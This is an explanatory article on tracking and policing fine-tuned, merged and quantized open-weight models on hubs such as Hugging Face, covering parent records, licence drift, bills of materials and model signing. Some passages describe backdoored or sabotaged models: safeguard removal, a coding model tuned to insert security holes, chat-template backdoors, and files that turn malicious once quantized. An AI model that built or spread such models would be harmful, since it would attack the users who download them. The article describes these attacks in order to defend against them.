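# Tracking and policing fine-tuned and merged open AI models

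## Derivative models and the hubs that host them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download. People who have the weights can run or change the model without asking its developer. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative, and people have published hundreds of thousands of them. Tracking derivatives means knowing which model each one came from and who published it. Policing them means finding the ones that carry malware, behave dangerously or break the terms of their parent model's licence, and then deciding what to do about them. Much of this work falls to the websites that host models for download, above all Hugging Face.

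Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. So people who modify an open-weight model today usually cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

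### Four ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same format. Any of the weights may change, most of them slightly, and the result is a complete model the same size as the original.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the user loads alongside a model's original weights, which stay unchanged. An illustrator might publish an adapter that makes an image model draw in a single style. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which expresses the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many,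 so adapters need few resources to train and are easy to share.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models without any training, often by taking a weighted average αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ of each pair of matrices, with α between 0 and 1. A hobbyist might average a coding model and a story-writing model that both descend from the same base.

Quantizing a model means storing its weights at lower precision. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy needs about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

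People also apply these operations in sequence. One person fine-tunes a model, another merges the result with a different model, and a third, who knows neither of them, uploads quantized copies of the merge.

### Hubs, model cards and file formats

A hub is a platform that hosts models for download. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai is a well-known one for image models. On Hugging Face, each model has its own repository, a folder with a version history. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes model cards and Spaces. A model card is a model's description page, meant to inform users of its limitations and biases, and it includes machine-readable fields for details such as the licence and the parent model. A Space is an application that runs in the browser, typically so that people can try a model without installing anything.

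Hugging Face builds family trees from the parent field. Visitors can filter models by their place in a "Model Tree", which lists the same four kinds of derivative: adapters, finetunes, quantizations and merges.

Three file formats come up repeatedly:

- Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run whatever code its author put inside.
- Safetensors holds only the weights and a header that describes them, so that opening the file runs no code.
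- GGUF packs the weights (usually quantized), the vocabulary and the settings into one file, for programs that run models on ordinary computers.

### Why a model is not like a package

Programmers have used a similar arrangement for much longer. Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, host reusable pieces of software. Someone who needs to read dates in many formats can install a package instead of writing the code again. Each package comes with its author's list of the other packages it needs and which versions will work. The installer downloads those packages, then the packages they need, and so on. These lists are fairly accurate because if the author forgets to include something, the software usually breaks for the first person who tries it on a clean machine.

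A derivative model runs equally well whether the uploader enters the right parent, enters the wrong one or leaves the field blank, so the need for a working model doesn't keep its record accurate. The file for a fine-tuned model, merge or quantized copy contains everything needed to run it, including the parent's weights in altered form. The software that loads it never has to fetch the parent or know its name.

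When a software package's maintainer fixes a security flaw, dependent programs can pick up the fix at their next installation, and the registry's records can be used to identify which packages the flaw affects. By contrast, existing derivatives do not change when a base developer (the maker of the model at the root of a family) corrects a fault and publishes new weights. Someone would have to redo each fine-tune on the corrected model to include the fix. Deleting the parent model does not disable derivatives already on people's disks, whereas removing a package from a registry can break installations that depend on it.

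An adapter resembles a software package in that it is useless without its base model, which its settings file normally names. But a modifier can permanently add the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W, and upload the sum, which no longer depends on the base model. Programmers sometimes do something similar by copying another project's code into their own, where no dependency list will show it, though a text search can often find the copied lines. When fine-tuning slightly changes every number in a model file, an exact search can't find the parent, so one has to compare the weights statistically.

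### How many there are, and how they are related

*Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of the company's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the latest count as more than 3 million public models and 1.5 million Spaces. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second million took 335. theCUBE Research counted 2.43 million model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, an increase of roughly 2,500 a day. Reviewing each new model for ten minutes would occupy over fifty people every day of the year. A large company could afford that, but a reviewer can learn very little about a model with several billion parameters in ten minutes.

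Few of these models have many users. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. A hub could therefore examine only those repositories closely and still cover nearly all downloads. But download counts are a poor measure of danger, because an attacker may target a single victim, and a rarely downloaded file can spread widely once somebody copies it elsewhere.

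A small group of models gets most of the use, but the degree of concentration is less certain than these percentages suggest. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, about twice as many as theCUBE Research's figures imply for a year later. Lifetime downloads do not go down, so the two counts presumably rest on different methods. Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models in its spring report. Longpre and colleagues attributed the same percentage to 2,875 models, which they got by pooling the top 200 from each of 265 weeks, and theirs looks like the correct version.

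Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives, but the count depends heavily on the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted over 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report, covering the first seven months of the year, that counted 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Google was second with 82,506. By the autumn report Qwen's total had passed 170,000, about what that daily rate would produce. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Some of the gap may come from copies on other hubs. Still, when estimates for the best-known open family differ by a factor of two, counts for obscure families are unlikely to be precise.

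The best source on the shape of model families is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a snapshot of nearly all of Hugging Face. The study uses the metadata of 1.86 million models and links each derivative to the parent its uploader declared. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model whose family had 147 members, including the base model. Granite had eighteen direct children, thirteen of them quantized copies and five of them fine-tunes. The family reached five generations, although only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one of those two had far more offspring than the other.

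Other families are much larger, and some are broad and shallow, with many derivatives directly under one base model. A family forms a tree if every model in it has a single parent. A merged model has two or more parents, so a family that includes one is not a tree, and tracing responsibility through the merge means following several lines of descent.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata text of related models. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. People who modify models seem to make the same changes independently, including a shift towards more permissive licences. The comparison covers only what uploaders wrote, so it cannot show whether the models behave alike. The family trees also rely on what uploaders wrote, so they omit any parent that an uploader did not declare.

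According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. A hub that takes two months to investigate a complaint will therefore often act after most of the downloads have happened.

### Three problems that need different controls

Unsafe models on hubs present at least three separate problems, though people often discuss them as one. A control that works on one problem can be useless against the others.

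A model file can carry malware. For example, a pickle file can contain hidden code that steals passwords when someone opens it. The attack works however good or bad the model is, and even if the file contains no working model. Because this is ordinary malware, the natural responses are scanning files and moving to formats that cannot run code.

A model can also do harm when it works as intended. A safeguard-removed model, which its maker has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, may come in a malware-free safetensors file with an accurate model card. A malware scanner will correctly pass it. Finding such models requires testing how they behave. A hub also needs a policy for handling them, since some people want them for legitimate research.

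Some models are published with missing or false information about their parentage or licence terms. Even when the file is free of malicious code and the model is harmless to use, this harms a base developer whose licence conditions have disappeared, or a company that builds a product on a model it had no right to sell. The remedies are better records, signatures from publishers, and methods for checking ancestry from the weights themselves.

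Some cases fall into more than one of these categories. For example, someone might fine-tune a coding model to put security holes in the programs it writes. The model is an attack on its user, but the fault is in the weights and no code runs when the file opens, so only a behavioural test could catch it. Losing track of which base model a model came from also makes the other problems worse. If researchers discover a hidden fault in a popular base model, the people who run its descendants need a warning, and a hub can only warn those it can identify.

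### Who can act

The base developer trains the original model, builds in whatever safeguards it has and chooses the licence. After publication its practical control is slight.

Modifiers are everyone who makes derivatives, from hobbyists to chip companies. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage base models for everyone else. Many people who think they are using a famous company's model have downloaded a file that someone else prepared. The account lmstudio-community, for example, republishes other developers' models in a form ready for the program LM Studio. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, it had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's.

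Companies also adapt models from other countries. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to Hugging Face's summer report as covered in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). A national rule aimed only at developers of base models would miss many of the models that the country's own companies publish.

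The hub can scan, label or remove any upload, and can require users to identify themselves before downloading it. It cannot see what people do with a copy afterwards. The makers of the software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama, still have some influence after the download, because their programs can reject a dangerous format or display a warning. The user makes the last decision, and may be the victim of a bad model or may have deliberately looked for one.

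On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main hub, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Huang also says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. The purchase would therefore let Nvidia set the rules for both its own uploads and its competitors'. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

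The deal has not closed. Fortune (2026) cited a securities filing that projected completion in the first half of 2027. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) confirmed that this was still the target, subject to regulatory clearance.

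## Recording a model's parents

Hugging Face records a model's parentage in the `base_model` line of its model card. This line gives the name of the parent's repository, or a list of names if the model is a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The uploader can also state the type in a second line, such as `base_model_relation: quantized`. The hub shows the parent on the model's page.

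The single `base_model` field covers all four kinds of derivative, which can cause confusion. In *Add base_model*, a 2024 discussion on the hub, a participant pointed out that merges already used the field to name the models they combined. If someone quantizes a merge and reuses its model card, the field still names the merge's parents, so the tree shows the quantized copy as a child of those parents instead of the merge. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company had considered classifying operations more finely but had chosen a single field.

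Uploaders fill in the field themselves, by using a form on the website, editing the card's text or sending the entry from a Python program. Many machine-learning libraries also add some metadata automatically during an upload. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the parent field as optional and unverified. Someone could therefore name a famous model as the parent of an unrelated file.

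People other than a model's owner can suggest corrections. Hugging Face once ran a volunteer sprint to fill in missing metadata, and its staff also propose additions. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, for example, staff member nielsr offered to add the parent, licence, library and task to another user's model. The owner has to accept such a proposal, which is unlikely if the account is abandoned.

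### How much is missing

More than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Bin Adil and Aamir take this estimate from Horwitz and colleagues' Model Atlas, a project to map the hub's family trees. The Atlas team had to fill gaps in its own dataset by inspecting the largest families by hand. Some of the 60% are base models, which have no parent to document, so the share of models with an unrecorded parent is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

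Other counts vary with the definition. Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) report in *HuggingGraph* that only 2.79% of 1.8 million models provide a model tree. Yet their graph contains about 306,000 derivatives, or 17% of the hub, so the 2.79% figure must come from a much stricter test. They also found about 550,000 models with no metadata beyond a name and nearly 400,000 that were empty. Laufer and colleagues found a model card of some kind for 67% of models.

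Missing parent records do more damage in long families, because one blank cuts a model off from everything above it. If 80% of modifiers named the parent correctly, the chance of an unbroken record would be 80% after one step but only 41% (0.8⁴) after four. Some chains are much longer. Rahman and colleagues traced one fine-tuned model back through 39 levels, and the 7,544 declared descendants of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B extended over 25 levels.

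### What a fuller record would hold

A repository's name doesn't identify its contents precisely, because the owner can replace the files at any time. A fuller record would include a hash of the parent's weight file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so someone with a copy could check whether it was the version the uploader meant. The record would also describe the operation in enough detail to repeat it, for example by giving the proportions of a merge, and identify any new training data. It would give both the parent's licence and the derivative's, so a reader could see whether the terms had changed.

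Software companies already keep a similar record called a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. In CycloneDX, a model's entry has a "pedigree" section that lists its ancestors. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording fine-tuning, quantization, adapters and other changes there. Each ancestor has its own entry, which can link to that ancestor's bill of materials, so a program can trace the model's ancestry. A developer can also list known descendants, but only those that exist at the time of writing.

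CycloneDX can also identify a model much more precisely than the `base_model` line. Its identifier for a Hugging Face model can include a commit hash, which specifies one version of the repository, and a file name, which helps when the repository holds several quantized copies of the same model. An example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* shows a fictional speech model with its parent's version number, a link to the parent's own record and a separate entry for the training data.

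But using the standard doesn't guarantee a precise record. The March guide's worked example is a version of Llama 3.2 that the company Unsloth prepared for its training software. The entry for Meta's original has no commit hash, so a reader could not tell which version Unsloth started from. Only a free-text description mentions fine-tuning.

SPDX is stricter about licences. Its AI profile requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for every AI package. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies. If someone labelled a Llama fine-tune as Apache 2.0, an auditor could enter Apache as declared and Meta's licence as concluded, and a program could detect the conflict. SPDX can handle parentage less well. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide that matches SPDX fields to sections of Hugging Face's model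 card, places the "finetuned_from" entry under general information about training. SPDX can also express relationships between packages, but a tool that followed this mapping would record the parent as text instead of as a link.

A bill of materials generated from a model card is missing whatever the card is missing. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. A licence appeared in 73% of records and training datasets in 39%. Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description.

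Some of these gaps are probably errors by the tool. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because Hugging Face's model card template has a section for one. More importantly, none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted identifies a parent model, so a derivative could have every field filled in and still have no recorded parent.

### How far use restrictions remain visible

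Some developers release models under licences that forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. Examples include Meta's Llama licences and OpenRAIL, a family of licences written for AI. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who finds a derivative can still discover these restrictions from public records. They collected the metadata and model cards of 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025.

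To find each model's parents, the team started with the `base_model` field and the hub's tags. They then searched the model card for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and checked repository names for endings such as "-GGUF", which marks a quantized copy. They matched each name against the full list of repositories and discarded names that matched nothing. They also excluded tables of benchmark results, which usually mention rival models that are not parents.

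This produced 1,033,781 links between parents and children. Because a merge has several links, the team found a parent for at most 48% of the repositories, even with the extra searching. That is consistent with the Model Atlas estimate.

The team checked the method on 417 repositories, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. About 94% of the program's links matched GPT-5's, and it found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 listed. The combined score fell to about 85% when the type of derivative also had to match. When GPT-5 found no parent, the program agreed only 69% of the time. GPT-5 read the same cards and tags as the program, so the test measures how well the program reads an uploader's claims and cannot detect false ones.

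Next, the team classified each model's licence as restrictive if it forbids harmful uses, permissive if it is a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and unknown otherwise. As written, this rule counts a clear non-commercial licence as unknown, so the unknown group is somewhat larger than the group of models whose uploaders left out their terms.

Finally, Xu and colleagues put each descendant of a restricted base model into one of four audit states:

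- **Missing:** the model's own terms are unknown.
- **Ambiguous:** the model has known terms, but an ancestor's are unknown, or it merges restrictive and permissive parents without enough evidence to settle which terms apply.
- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive label, but an ancestor's OpenRAIL licence requires derivatives to keep its restrictions.
- **Decidable:** none of these problems applies.

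The auditable share is the proportion of models that are either decidable or inconsistent. Inconsistent models count because the public evidence is good enough to expose the conflict.

The 1,916 restricted base models had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. Xu and colleagues first measured retention, the proportion of descendants that still show a use restriction. Retention fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps, so it is about 2^(−h/1.31) after h steps. The curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and about 2.5% after seven.

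The auditable share follows a different path. It is 0.38 after one step, rises above 0.5 at times between the second and fourth steps, and then drops to 0.26 at the sixth and 0.09 at the seventh. In the first generation, 38% of models are auditable, while the curve has 59% of them keeping their restrictions. There are three reasons why these numbers need not agree.

Retention and the auditable share measure different things. A fine-tune that replaces an OpenRAIL licence with Apache 2.0 has lost its restriction but remains auditable. A merge that keeps the restriction but has another parent with unknown terms is ambiguous, so it counts towards retention but not towards the auditable share. Retention also counts pairs of a restricted source and a descendant, so a merge with three restricted ancestors can count three times, while the auditable share counts each model once. Finally, the 59% comes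 from a smooth curve fitted to all the distances, whereas 0.38 is the observed value at one distance.

Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first distance at which no more than 20% of models are auditable, which is seven steps. The horizon is still seven with a threshold of 10% and six with 30%, but it drops to one with 40%, because fewer than 40% of direct children are auditable. Most derivatives are within a few steps of their base model, so poor auditability at one step affects many more people than the collapse at seven, and a hub that fixed only its deepest family trees would miss most of the problem.

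### Licences drift towards permissive terms

Missing terms account for the largest part of the loss, but some uploaders replace a parent's terms with looser ones. Laufer and colleagues observed licences shifting from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. (A copyleft licence lets people modify a work if they pass on the same freedoms.) A typical change is from a Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0. In the conference version of the study, they add that these changes often violate the parent's licence.

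Merging seems to make this slightly more likely. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of uploaders gave a merge a permissive licence when it combined restrictive and non-restrictive parents, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restrictive. The gap persisted after they matched similar merges, but the matched groups still differed in age, so changing habits on the hub could explain some of it.

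Developers also drop licence restrictions when they put models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. A later study by much the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences survived the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, while every category of licence that imposes substantial obligations survived in less than 7%.

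Only 4.2% of licences written specifically for AI survived the last step. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 did not keep an AI-specific one. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot satisfy a licence's terms choose a permissive label or none.

These figures probably overstate the number of actual breaches. An application's MIT label may cover only its own code and leave the model under its original terms. Comparing labels also can't settle whether a dataset's licence legally binds a model trained on it. The study covers only the 7.1% of models that declare their training data, and nobody knows whether their publishers are more careful than average. Still, the figures establish that a permissive label on a derivative is a poor guide to the terms of the models and datasets it was built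 from.

According to Jewitt and colleagues, 10% of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model has a definite licence but the dataset it was built from has none. Clarifying the terms of a few popular datasets would therefore do more good than sending reminders to thousands of small publishers.

### Three rules a hub could adopt

Xu and colleagues simulated three ways for a hub to fill in unknown terms:

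- **Inherit the strictest terms:** if any ancestor with known terms is restrictive, the model becomes restrictive. If the known terms are all permissive, it becomes permissive, and if no ancestor has known terms, it stays unknown.
- **Propagate automatically:** the model takes its ancestors' terms only if they all agree. If they conflict, it becomes ambiguous.
- **Require a declaration:** the model inherits terms where it can, and becomes restrictive if there is nothing to inherit.

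They assumed the hub would reach only some of the models with unknown terms, chose which ones at random, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The table shows the average governance horizon in steps, which is seven without any rule.

| Share of unknown models reached | Inherit the strictest terms | Propagate automatically | Require a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
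| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 | over 30 |

The averages at 75% are unstable. When declarations were required, the horizon ranged from eight steps to over thirty, depending on which models the hub happened to reach. A few heavily reused models with unknown terms can make thousands of descendants ambiguous, so a real hub that starts with those models should do better than the simulation.

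Inheritance fails when no ancestor has declared anything. For example, someone might merge an OpenRAIL model with a story-writing model whose uploader left both the parent and the licence blank. The story-writing model has nothing to inherit, so its terms stay unknown under both inheritance rules. This makes the terms of the merge ambiguous, along with those of everything people build from it. Requiring a declaration solves this by giving the story-writing model a restrictive label.

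Xu and colleagues regard these "orphan" models as the main structural obstacle, but their own results suggest a more limited role, at least for the horizon. Every model in that measurement descends from a restricted base model, so orphans affect it only when someone merges them in. With full coverage, the inheritance rules also push the horizon beyond thirty steps. Orphans are a bigger problem outside the measurement, in whole families where nobody ever declared any terms, because no inheritance rule can help there.

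A restrictive default would hurt honest uploaders. If a student trained a small weather model from scratch, intended it for anyone to use and forgot the licence field, the hub would attach restrictions the student never chose. Companies that filter by licence would skip the model, and its derivatives would inherit those restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues cite an estimate that 65% of models on Hugging Face have no recognizable licence tag, which amounts to nearly two million on a hub of three million models.

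The default still has a legal argument in its favour. As Jewitt and colleagues note, the owner of a work without a licence keeps full copyright, so nobody had clear permission to use the student's model anyway. The student could also correct the label in a minute. But many repositories have no active owner to correct the label, and a hub cannot write licence terms on someone else's behalf. The hub would also have to decide which uses "restrictive" forbids, which the simulation does not specify.

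The simulation also counts any definite label as progress, even a wrong one. People who must choose a licence to finish an upload may pick whichever causes the least trouble, and the drift towards permissive licences suggests that this would often be Apache or MIT. Xu and colleagues could detect some of those mistakes by comparing a model with its ancestors, but only if the uploader had named the parent. I therefore expect a required parent field to be more useful than a required licence field.

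### Whether package registries do better

Xu and colleagues compared their results with PyPI to find out whether all open ecosystems lose track of licence terms in this way. They started with packages under the GPL, a strong copyleft licence, and traced the packages that depend on them. They scored each licence's restrictiveness from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strong copyleft). The average score fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth step. It rose to 0.78 at the sixth step, but only 80 packages remained by then.

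An exponential curve fits these numbers poorly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face is specific to how people derive models from other models' weights. The comparison does not support this conclusion because it uses two different measures. The PyPI curve measures how strict the licences are, while the auditable share measures whether anyone can tell which terms apply. A package with a clear MIT licence scores 0 on the PyPI scale but is fully auditable. The team also excluded packages whose licence they could not identify, although unknown terms are the main cause of failure on Hugging Face.

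Retention is a closer counterpart, since it also tracks whether restrictions persist. After one step, PyPI's average score is 0.53, slightly below the fitted retention of 59% on Hugging Face. After four steps, PyPI is higher, at 0.30 against about 12%. Even this comparison is rough, because an average score is not a percentage of packages, and the GPL's conditions on sharing code differ from a ban on surveillance.

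PyPI's main advantage is that its dependency lists are mostly accurate. Licences still change from one package to the next, but an auditor can usually trace the dependencies and see where. Model hubs could get part of this benefit if the tools that make derivative models recorded the parents. A program that quantizes or merges models has to open the parents' files, so it could write their names and hashes into the new model's record without any input from the uploader. The uploader could still delete or alter the entry before publishing, unless the tool also signed it.

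## Proving who published a file

A tool can write a parent model's name and hash into a new model's record, but other people can rely on that entry only if they can tell whether someone has changed it. Digital signatures, which depend on hashes, make this possible. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using SHA-256, the most common hash function. But a hash alone shows only that two copies match. An attacker who replaces the model on a download page can also replace the hash beside it.

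A publisher has a pair of keys and uses the secret, private one to turn a file's hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding the private key approved exactly this file. The user still has to find out whose key it is, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe for years. PyPI used to accept such signatures, made with a program called PGP, but has since disabled them, according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the replacement.

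### What package registries built

The replacement ties a signature to an account or an automated process instead of a long-lived key. It builds on trusted publishing, which lets a project release software without storing a password. PyPI adopted this first, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. A release now works roughly like this:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a script that a service such as GitHub runs automatically.
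2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies the workflow and its repository.
3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's registration and accepts the upload.
4. The workflow also presents its identity to Sigstore, a free signing service, which issues a short-lived certificate linking that identity to a new public key.
5. The workflow signs the package and then discards the private key.
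6. Sigstore adds the signature and the identity to a public log from which nobody can quietly remove entries.

Users can then check for a name instead of a key. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a certificate that contains the address of the release workflow in the repository of undici, a JavaScript web client. Maintainers can also search the log for signatures made in their name that they don't recognise.

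The workflow can sign an attestation, which is a statement about how it built the package. The attestation lists the repository, the exact version of the source code and the workflow, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. npm calls this provenance. PyPI added its own version in November 2024, following the PEP 740 specification.

SLSA, a security framework, grades how far a user can trust such a statement. Build Level 1 requires only that the statement exists. At Level 2, a hosted service has to run the build and sign the statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing key. npm's provenance meets Level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

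PyPI's annual review (PyPI, 2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025. Attestations are still rare across whole registries. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found them on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excluded the many that nobody maintains.

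### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a version of this system for models in June 2025. A large model may consist of dozens of weight files, plus settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover all of them. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It saves the result in a small separate file, so the model doesn't change.

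The downloader runs a second program and gives it the identity they expect the signer to have, such as a company's e-mail address. The program hashes the downloaded files, compares the hashes with the manifest, and checks that the signature came from that identity. The check fails if someone has altered even one file. Checking every file matters because an attacker can leave the weights unchanged and put a backdoor in the template that formats conversations.

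Publishers can sign models through Sigstore, with a company certificate, or with an ordinary key pair. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue. Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others contributed to the OpenSSF project, but that doesn't mean they sign their own models. Hugging Face doesn't require signatures for uploads, and there seems to be no count of signed models to compare with the figures for packages. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face might make signing more common there.

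### A signed model, a fine-tune and a quantized copy

Suppose a company called Northwind publishes a chat model. Ana, who has no connection to the company, fine-tunes it to answer tenants' legal questions. Someone using the name quantbox then makes a 4-bit copy of Ana's model, and most users download that copy. All three sign their files.

Northwind's signature proves that someone in control of its signing identity approved the original files. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this signature cannot cover Ana's version. Ana's signature proves that someone using Ana's account approved the fine-tuned files, but it doesn't prove that they came from Northwind's model. Ana can claim that they did by including the hash of Northwind's weights in the signed record. Nobody can then alter the claim unnoticed, but it could still be false.

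The quantized copy has the same problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. A user who checks all three signatures learns the names of the three publishers, but still has to rely on Ana's and quantbox's claims about how the files are linked.

Other people can in principle check quantbox's work by quantizing Ana's model again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai tested whether this was possible for 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data appeared to be available. But none recorded the software environment used for the quantization, so none passed.

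This was a strict test, because it required publishers to have recorded everything. In a smaller trial, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. The model cards had enough information to rebuild only one. They could reproduce seven after adding the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They also tried to recompute one model's calibration file from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly, so quantizers need to publish that file too.

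A comparison that tolerates small differences would be easier to pass but also easier to fool. Liu and Tsai changed the numbers that represent a single word by amounts small enough to pass as rounding differences, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact comparison is practical because, with the compiler setting fixed, the tested machines produced identical files for the main formats with almost no loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the usual quantizing program, had not yet made that setting the default.

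Software packages do better, but by less than one might expect. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from their public source code, ignoring harmless differences. Their figures imply that this worked for about 27% of npm packages without attestations and 65% of those on crates.io, the Rust registry. Packages with attestations did better, mostly because their maintainers had tidier build processes. The information recorded in the attestations added at most 3.6 percentage points.

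Debian, a Linux distribution, avoids much of this problem by building packages on its own servers. A hub could do the same for quantized copies, because llama.cpp can quantize a model on an ordinary processor. The hub could then sign a statement identifying the model each copy came from, so nobody would have to trust quantbox.

Ana's step is harder to check because repeating a fine-tune takes much more computation than repeating a quantization, and the result is even less likely to match exactly. An attestation of the training run would have to include hashes of the starting weights, the training data and the finished model, along with the code, settings and random seed. Ana could keep the tenants' letters private and publish only their hash, which would let an auditor confirm later which data Ana had used.

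The attestation would also need a signer other than Ana, because a record from Ana's own script is no more reliable than Ana's model card. A cloud company that runs the training could sign it, or a processor with secure hardware could certify which program ran on which inputs. OpenSSF plans to add fields for training data and hardware to its format, but these would still be the publisher's own claims if the publisher fills them in.

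### Malicious files with valid signatures

Even a complete chain would not show that a model is safe. Northwind could sign a model that gives dangerous advice, and every check would pass. Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. Quantbox could quantize such a model correctly, and anyone who repeated the quantization would get the same harmful file.

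Package registries also show how signing fails when attackers steal a publisher's access. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. The registry accepted these releases because the tokens were valid.

A release made with a stolen token usually lacks the provenance that the project's own workflow would have added. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has offered an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from twelve past attacks, and it caught 17. The others belonged to packages with no earlier evidence to compare against. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided 36 of the 41,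 because registries usually removed them within hours.

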